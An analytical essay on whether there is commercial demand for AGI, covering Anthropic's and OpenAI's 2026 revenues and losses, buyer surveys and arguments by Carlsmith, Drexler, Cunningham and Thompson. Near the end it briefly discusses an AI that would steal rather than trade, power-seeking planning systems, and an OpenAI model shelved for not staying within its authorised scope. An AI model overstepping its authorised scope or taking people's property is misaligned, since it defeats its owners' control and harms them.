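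Anthropic relies on the big cloud companies for sales as well as computing. About 48 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which also sell their own AI products. Amazon and Google are also among its largest shareholders, so they can profit from sales of Claude, from Anthropic's spending on computing and from their shares in the company.

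### When a supplier becomes a rival

Application companies have to worry that a model developer will sell directly to their customers. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, competes with Cursor, which buys Anthropic's models. IT之家's *Anthropic 招股书披露生态打法* (2026) reports that more than half of the customers who spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic now use both its developer platform and one of its applications, up from about 30 per cent at the end of 2025.

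Legal software faces the same competition. Early in 2026 Anthropic released an add-on that helps its office agent, Claude Cowork, review contracts. Shares in Thomson Reuters and RELX, which sell legal research products, fell more than 10 per cent in a day. Investors may have overreacted, since the add-on had hardly any sales record, but they thought a general system with legal instructions could take business from specialised products.

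OpenAI now sells a version of its office agent, ChatGPT Work, for investment banking and equity research. It also has a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra, aimed at high-volume work such as processing invoices. So the company in the toaster argument that wanted an invoice sorter could buy one from a developer of general models.

A developer can also cut off an application company's access to its models. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI would buy the coding company Windsurf, Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. After SpaceX, which owns the developer of the rival Grok models, bought Cursor, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (28 August 2026) that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the date.

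Jan Karstens, the technology chief of the software company Avantra, told ITPro that in the summer of 2026 the authorities ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its top models. He said Anthropic could comply in time only by switching the models off for everyone, and that companies prepared to change models barely noticed.

Application companies can limit this danger by using several developers' models, as Cursor and Harvey do. Competition between developers also helps application companies get better prices. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the corporate card company Ramp, finds that big customers can get discounts from both OpenAI and Anthropic. If many models are good enough and easy to swap, an application company may keep more of the revenue than the 2025 split in spending suggests. Developers keep more if one of them has a model customers insist on.

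When an application company loses customers to Claude Code or ChatGPT Work, those customers still get a product for their particular trade, but one company now supplies both the general model and the adaptation. The evidence so far is much worse for the survival of specialised companies than for the demand for specialised products.

### Whether the sales cover the costs

Under the break-even condition, a general system can have many customers and still fail to recover its fixed cost. Anthropic now comes close to covering all its operating costs, including the cost of training new models. Over the first nine months of 2026, it had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, or about four cents for every dollar of sales. The loss shrank because the company grew so much in a year. For all of 2025, its operating loss was $8.06 billion on revenue of $4.59 billion.

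Its net loss for those nine months was much larger, at $104 billion. But Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) attributes about $94.3 billion of this to an accounting charge. The charge arose because the financial instruments Anthropic had issued to investors gained value as the company's valuation rose, and it was not money spent on running Claude.

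Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly to $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs more than computing under long-term contracts, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation programme. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable, citing positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

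That may be a fair description of 2026, but Anthropic has also promised to spend $900.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, with payments extending to 2045. It must pay $70.7 billion of that in the year to September 2027. If revenue stayed at October's annualised level of $81 billion, those payments would take 87% of it, so Anthropic needs continued growth to afford its commitments.

OpenAI is much further from covering its costs. In the third quarter it reported an operating loss of $10.9 billion, spending about $2.09 for each dollar of revenue. Its adjusted operating margin improved from minus 150 per cent in the second quarter to minus 109 per cent in the third. Even so, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's judgment that the company "remains far off from profitability".

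Losses like these include the cost of serving more than a billion free users and training future models, so they don't show that OpenAI loses money every time a paying customer uses a model. OpenAI could cut its training budget and report much smaller losses for a while, but customers might then move to a competitor with a better model. Any judgment of whether the business works therefore has to include training costs.

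Some of the demand may also depend on investors' money. In Ramp's data, the median start-up with venture capital spent $76 per employee per month on AI, compared with $7 at firms owned by private equity. If investors cut their funding for start-ups, developers might lose some of their best customers. Ramp also found that customers used more tokens in August and September 2026, but their spending on tokens barely grew because prices fell. This is consistent with buyers getting more work done for the same budget, which is bad news for a developer with huge fixed commitments.

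Some customers buy general models to help build competing ones. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. For the first nine months, that would be between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), these customers probably include other AI developers training their models on Claude's answers. Their purchases count as revenue, but some may have helped competitors take later sales from Anthropic.

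### Whether buyers profit

If companies buy AI for what it helps them produce, they should eventually cut spending that doesn't pay off. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, found that 37 per cent of companies reported some effect of AI on their operating profit, no higher than a year earlier. Yet the share of companies with revenue above $1 billion that were expanding their use of agents had risen from 27 to 40 per cent.

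Executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues reported even less effect. About nine in ten saw no change in employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4 per cent over the next three years. More than two-thirds of the executives regularly used AI themselves, but average use was only an hour and a half a week.

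Small firms are more positive. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* found that 44 per cent of small businesses described AI's financial impact as completely or mostly positive, 7.5 per cent as mostly or completely negative, and 27 per cent saw no impact so far. The owner of a ten-person firm may notice savings that would be hard to see in a large company's accounts, but owners are also judging their own purchases, which may bias their answers.

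Part of the disappointment may come from how little most companies spend. A general model that costs $75 a month per office worker pays for itself if it saves each worker two hours a month, at $40 an hour. For 1,000 workers, the bill is $900,000 a year. A company with a billion dollars in revenue could double or lose that investment without a noticeable change in its total profit. This explanation is weaker for companies that spend tens of millions on Claude, and those companies matter most to Anthropic's revenue.

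None of these surveys compares general models with special-purpose tools. A company that gets no measurable profit from AI might have chosen the wrong product or used a suitable one badly. In the Goldman Sachs survey, nearly three-quarters of the owners who used AI had no formal policy on how employees should use it, and only 15 per cent of all those surveyed had fully built AI into their core operations.

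### The special-purpose AI that sales leave out

Sales of general models are easy to find because a few large companies sell them. Sales of special-purpose machine learning are much harder to count. A bank may buy fraud detection as part of its payment software, and a factory may buy a camera with built-in inspection software. Many companies also build such tools for themselves, so there is no sale to count. Meta, for example, had revenue of more than $160 billion in 2024, nearly all of it from advertising that its own ranking models help choose and place.

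Official surveys can at least count the firms that use each kind of AI. Podnikatel.cz's *Zdvojnásobil se počet českých firem, které používají AI* reports Czech Statistical Office figures showing that 31 per cent of Czech firms use AI to generate text, code or speech, while 8 per cent use machine learning to analyse data and 5 per cent use image recognition. But only 17 per cent pay for cloud tools based on generative AI, and the survey doesn't measure how much each firm spends. One bank may pay more for a fraud detector than hundreds of small firms pay for chatbot subscriptions.

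The estimates that cover both general-purpose and special-purpose AI measure potential value rather than spending. McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023) estimated that older machine learning and analytics could eventually add $11.0 trillion to $17.7 trillion a year to the world economy, and that the specific business uses of generative AI it examined could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion. McKinsey made these forecasts before coding agents resembled today's, so the balance may have shifted. The forecasts still suggest that Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue could keep growing for years without general models overtaking the narrow systems that companies already run.

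## Whether demand extends to a system that can do most human work

Anthropic's and OpenAI's customers have bought systems that people still direct, correct and combine with other software. Buying AGI would be more like hiring staff than buying software. Today's sales suggest that companies will pay for a broad system once it does their work well enough, but they are only indirect evidence about step 6 of the toaster argument, the claim that firms will have little reason to build AGI.

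### Competing for wages

The commercial case for AGI starts from how much the world pays for work. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) writes that companies could capture a significant fraction of the world's $100 trillion in annual output by automating away labour costs. Aguirre wants governments to stop companies from building AGI.

Economists often assume that labour receives about two-thirds of that output, which would be $67 trillion a year. If the true share is nearer to half, it would be $50 trillion. Software spending is on the order of a trillion dollars a year, and Menlo Ventures estimated that companies spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025. If labour's share is two-thirds, a system that could take over 1 per cent of the world's paid work would be competing for $670 billion a year.

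The seller would collect much less than that. Suppose competition between developers pushes the price of this work down to a tenth of the wages it replaces. Revenue would then be $67 billion, about half of what Anthropic and OpenAI together now earn in a year. To bring spending back to $670 billion, buyers would have to order ten times as much work. They might do so for some kinds of work. For example, a company that pays a lawyer to review one contract in 50 could have all of them reviewed. But buyers wouldn't need ten times as many tax returns. Much of the world's wage bill also pays for physical work, which a system limited to intellectual work couldn't do.

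Sellers of special-purpose tools also compete for the money firms spend on wages. If a tool makes five bookkeepers 25 per cent more productive, four of them can do the work of five, and the firm saves one salary, just as it would with a machine that replaced one bookkeeper. But if the tools can do only 60 per cent of a job, their sellers can't compete for the wages paid for the other 40 per cent. Aguirre defines AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and thinks this combination would let companies replace people wholesale.

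### Demand for systems that plan

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gives a more detailed account of the incentives. He considers AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or business strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans based on a model of the world, and they understand their strategic situation, including what they could do with more power. Carlsmith doesn't require such a system to be AGI, but a system that did most intellectual work would probably have to plan.

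He gives three reasons to expect companies to build these systems:

- Planning is useful. Selling a product or running an experiment means choosing actions by their likely consequences, often with little room for trial and error. Carlsmith puts the most weight on this reason.
- Available techniques may favour it. Developers lack training data for many tasks, so the most efficient way to automate them may be to train one system that learns new tasks quickly and then fine-tune it.
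- Planning may arise by accident. A system trained hard enough on something else, such as predicting text, might start to plan even if its developers didn't intend it.

Only the first reason requires buyers to want planning. Carlsmith compares the others to a market for tables. If the cheapest tables are made of flammable wood, companies have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if customers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones. Similarly, companies that only want their invoices sorted could end up paying for AGI if it were the cheapest way to sort them. This is a serious problem for step 6, because developers could have a reason to build something no customer asked for. But the argument depends on the general system being cheaper, which is unlikely for tasks with enormous volumes.

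Carlsmith concedes that translation and protein classification don't seem to require planning, and that specialisation has benefits in many settings, such as factory work. He adds that highly specialised systems may have less need to plan or to understand their situation. He also thinks people have often been wrong to predict that AI will need an ability because humans use it for the same task. Self-driving cars, for example, operate with little understanding of the wider world. He thinks the systems he describes might not be an important part of the economy.

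In 2021 he was unsure whether models like GPT-3 did any high-level planning when they wrote code. Programmers now spend heavily on Claude Code, which does plan its work, so companies will evidently pay for planning when a person sets the goal. It is less clear whether they would pay for a system that understands its own strategic position, since a programmer has no obvious use for one.

Carlsmith also quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who argued in 2018 that buyers want AI that acts rather than AI that gives advice. Branwen wrote that people want to be at their destination without driving, not to get good directions from Google Maps. That seems right, but a Waymo car, which can do little else, can take them there. Wanting results instead of advice gives buyers a reason to choose autonomous AI, but that AI has to be general only if the result they want is broad, such as making a company more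 profitable.

### Whether human-level minds are scarce

Some sceptics think AGI would be useless because the world already has billions of general intelligences in its people. The online discussion *AGI won't be a big deal* puts the number at six billion. Sceptics add that many capable people can't find good jobs and some would work for a few dollars an hour. If human intelligence is plentiful and often unused, a company seems to have little reason to buy an artificial kind.

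Wages are evidence that trained ability is scarce, even though minds are plentiful. A company that pays a tax lawyer $100 an hour can't save money by hiring an unemployed person for $3, because that person doesn't know tax law. Each new person takes years to train, whereas a developer can train a system once and copy it. A firm that needs 500 extra tax advisers from January to April would struggle to hire them, but it could rent 500 copies of a system that can do the work.

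The sceptics' best evidence is the market for remote work. The economist Tom Cunningham used to argue at OpenAI that demand for online labour indicates what artificial labour would be worth, and companies outsource only a small share of the economy to workers overseas. In his unfinished draft *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham now attributes the small share to differences in quality, since many people do well-paid jobs entirely over the internet. This is a good answer for a system as capable as those people, but a system no better than the cheapest remote workers would still face the same limited demand as they do.

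The sceptics would also be right if AGI cost more than a person. A commenter in the online discussion guesses, without measurements, that an AGI would use 1 per cent as much energy as a human worker and work four times as long, and so be 400 times as cheap to run. IBM's Ruchir Puri thinks AI systems draw about a thousand times as much power as a brain. That is 20 kilowatts, or $2 of electricity an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, excluding the cost of the chips.

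Suppose chips and electricity together cost $16 an hour for a system that works as fast as a person. The system would be much cheaper than the tax lawyer but far too expensive to replace a clerk who earns $3 an hour. If the cost halves every year, which is a cautious assumption given recent price falls, it drops to $2 after three years, less than the clerk earns. Even before prices fall, a system that worked ten times as fast as a person for the same $16 an hour would do an hour's human work for $1.60.

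The sceptics have a stronger case when they say that ten times as many minds wouldn't achieve ten times as much. Equipment, materials and time often limit how fast research can go. More scientists can't shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for two years. This limits what AGI could add to the world, but a company can gain from cheaper work even if the world gains little. A law firm that gets $5 million worth of routine work done for $500,000 is better off even if the world already has plenty of lawyers.

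### Many specialised services instead of one system

A company might get all this work done without AGI by using many specialised services. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) develops this idea under the name Comprehensive AI Services. In this scenario, developers automate more and more of AI research, including the design, training and testing of new systems. That makes new services cheaper to create, and some of those services help create others. Eventually the services together can do any task people want done, and can produce a new service when a new task appears.

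Drexler concludes that AGI agents, meaning agents that modify themselves and pursue their own goals in the world, "offer no compelling value". He argues that people value an AI system for the service it provides and care about that service's quality, reliability and cost. Separate services also have advantages over a single agent, because engineers can test each one by itself, reuse the ones that work and have competing services check one another's results. In effect, Drexler extends premises 1 and 4 of the toaster argument to the whole economy.

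Drexler denies that there is much demand for a particular design, but he agrees that people want general capability. He writes that the "C" in CAIS is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI, and that one of the services would coordinate the others behind a seamless interface. A customer who could bring any intellectual task to that interface would have something that meets the usual definitions of AGI. A service that can develop any other service is also about as general as a product can be.

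Critics reply that a general system could use the same specialised services, and use them better than a person. Someone has to choose each service, read its result and decide what to do next. If a project has 40 steps and a specialised service takes two seconds on each, a person who needs five minutes per step for these tasks will take more than three hours. A general system that needs ten seconds per step for them will finish in eight minutes. Faster services would barely help the person, because the services take only 80 seconds of the total.

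Drexler would presumably answer that coordination can be one more service. He also argues that competition gives companies little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. This is plausible because such decisions are rare. If a board takes a week to approve a two-year plan, the approval adds less than 1 per cent to the time. Having a person in the middle of routine work causes much more delay. Carlsmith expects pressure to automate those roles as AI gets faster, although he thinks human involvement could be a useful check.

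Carlsmith also shows how hard it may be to tell the two kinds of product apart. To automate a chief executive's planning, a company could buy one system to propose plans and another to predict their effect on earnings. A third would predict whether human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth would divide it into tasks. None of these special-purpose tools would pursue the company's goals by itself, but together they would form a strategic planner that does.

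*Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* makes the opposite prediction about what developers will build. It argues that training many separate AIs makes little economic sense, because a developer gets more from putting its computation and data into one very large model, which can absorb new skills such as image generation. Since 2019, developers have mostly moved in this direction. Google, for example, replaced its specialised olympiad systems with a version of Gemini. But today's agents also use search engines, calculators and programs like AlphaFold, so Drexler's division of labour survives between the large model and its tools.

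Specialised services could also reduce the demand for AGI by arriving first. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel suggests that AI systems may become more general gradually. The first system able to do everything a person can might then appear when many highly capable systems of varying breadth already exist. Its sellers would have to compete with those systems as well as with human workers.

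Suppose a company once paid $10 million a year for office work, and existing AI now does $8 million worth of it for $500,000. The company now spends $2.5 million a year, so AGI could save it at most that much, a quarter of what AGI could have saved if it had come first. The company might still pay well for AGI, because no cheaper product can do the remaining $2 million worth of work.

### What standard economic models predict

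Cunningham looks at what happens when AGI enters an ordinary economic model. His definition is demanding: AGI can do every task that any human can do, including physical tasks through a robot. He treats it as a perfect substitute for human labour in the formula

*Y* = *A* × *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3),

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital such as buildings and machines, *L* is labour, and *A* is productivity. He imagines that the United States starts with 100 million human-equivalent systems and that their number doubles every year.

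If total labour doubles and nothing else changes, output grows by 59 per cent. Cunningham's draft gives a third, which seems to be a mistake. Growth would be slower at first because the number of people doesn't double. With about 170 million human workers, an increase from 100 million to 200 million systems raises total labour by 37 per cent and output by 23 per cent, which is still about ten times the normal growth rate of a rich country.

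The model also predicts what the systems could earn if employers pay each worker, human or machine, what one more worker would add to output. Doubling the amount of labour lowers that pay by 21 per cent, but twice as much labour is paid, so total pay rises by 59 per cent. In this model, the market for AGI keeps growing even as each system gets cheaper. This result follows from the model's formula, which always gives labour two-thirds of output. If extra workers were of little use without more land or machines, labour's share would fall and the market could shrink.

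Perfect substitution is an even more important assumption. Many economists expect slower growth because production depends on every step, so the steps that AI can't do will hold back the rest. Cunningham replies that if such steps remain, AGI hasn't arrived. That is true under his definition, but a system that does only *most* intellectual work would leave some steps undone. Suppose a project has ten equally long tasks that have to be done in order, and AI does nine of them instantly. The project takes a tenth as long as before, but a faster AI wouldn't shorten it further. The model's most spectacular predictions therefore don't apply to the weaker kind of AGI, though many companies would pay a lot to finish projects in a tenth of the time.

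Another objection is that companies adopt new technology slowly. Cunningham supposes that each year the economy closes only 3.5 per cent of the gap between what it produces and what it could produce. Actual output then nearly triples in five years if potential output doubles every year, and rises by about two-thirds if potential output grows by 59 per cent a year. Slow adoption greatly reduces growth, but either result would still be extraordinary.

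According to Cunningham, experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute predict that rapid AI progress would add only 1.5 per cent to GDP growth between 2025 and 2050, compared with slow progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Cunningham finds the forecast hard to reconcile with the models. The experts may expect obstacles that the models leave out, such as regulation or customers who prefer to deal with people. He doubts that this preference will matter much, since over the past 200 years people have largely replaced local tailors and musicians with factory-made clothes and recordings.

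Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives a simpler reason why general problem-solving is valuable: it saves people from having to explain how to do a task. A lawyer whose car is making an odd noise asks a mechanic to fix it, because that is easier than finding the fault and describing the repair. Someone who buys a special-purpose tool has to know which tool will solve the problem. Thompson doesn't estimate how much this saving is worth.

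His formal model is about whether a superintelligence that cares nothing for people would trade with them or rob them. It gains *E* by buying the zinc it needs, *S* by stealing it without punishment, and −*P* by stealing it and being punished, where

*S* > *E* > −*P*.

The superintelligence trades if it expects people to punish theft, and people will do so if they lose less by punishing it than they lose from the theft. The model doesn't estimate what customers would pay, but it shows that the case for AGI assumes companies can keep what the system produces. If the system might take a company's property, it could be not worth buying even if it excelled at every task. OpenAI's decision to shelve a model that didn't stay within its authorised scope suggests that developers already face a milder version of this problem.

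### Developers as their own customers

AI developers employ expensive researchers and programmers, so they have a use for systems that can do their work. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. If this trend continued, Anthropic would have a strong reason to build more capable systems even if its customers were satisfied with the existing ones.

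The figure relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work Claude led. A large share of the work also doesn't necessarily mean a large gain in speed or quality, because Claude might lead many small projects while the most valuable ones depend on people. Research at an AI company involves a lot of programming, which general models do unusually well, so the figure is weak evidence of how soon Claude could lead a quarter of the work at a hospital or a construction firm.

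Claude's share of Anthropic's work also doesn't show that AI research requires AGI. Drexler expected developers to automate the research with a growing set of services, and Claude's share fits his account as well as it fits the idea of a single general researcher.

A developer can't cover its costs by using its own system unless somebody eventually buys something. Suppose a developer spends $2 billion a year on research staff and AI takes over a quarter of their work. The developer saves $500 million, which is less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure commitments for the year to September 2027. Speed could be worth more, because the developer could release a better model and start earning money from it sooner. But that money comes from customers, so the developer's own demand for AGI mostly depends on customers' demand.

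### Reasons to build AGI other than sales

Some people wanted to build AGI long before they had anything to sell. Aguirre points out that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all founded specifically to build it. DeepMind's stated mission was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Founders also talk of curing diseases and reversing ageing. Aguirre suspects that power is a motive too, since each company or country believes that intelligence brings power and that it would use that power most responsibly. These aims explain why companies started work on AGI without customers, but not how they can pay for it now that it costs far more than most founders could afford.

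Governments could pay for a system that can do most human work. Aguirre thinks they talk publicly about economic and scientific leadership, but privately see AGI as a possible military revolution comparable to nuclear weapons. Outsiders can't easily check this, but the comparison is useful because nuclear weapons never needed a commercial market. Each government's willingness to pay depended on what its rivals might build. If governments come to see AGI the same way, step 6 could fail even if every company preferred special-purpose tools.

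Military needs can be specific too. A navy that wants to find submarines can buy a submarine detector, and Drexler argues that military competition calls for particular services rather than AGI agents. A government is more likely to want AGI if it fears that rivals could gain an advantage it can't identify in advance. A company might see the same option value in a general system, but a government can't count on renting the system later from a rival state.

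Governments could also prevent AGI, even if many companies wanted to buy it. Aguirre proposes hard limits on the computation used to train and run AI, and thinks regulators could enforce them because only a few companies make the specialised chips. He says that large majorities of the public want slower development and don't want AI that is smarter than people and would replace them. People might vote for those limits even if the companies they work for would buy AGI.

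Drexler sees no compelling practical reason to build AGI agents, but he still expects somebody to build them unless others actively prevent it, because so many people dream of creating AGI.
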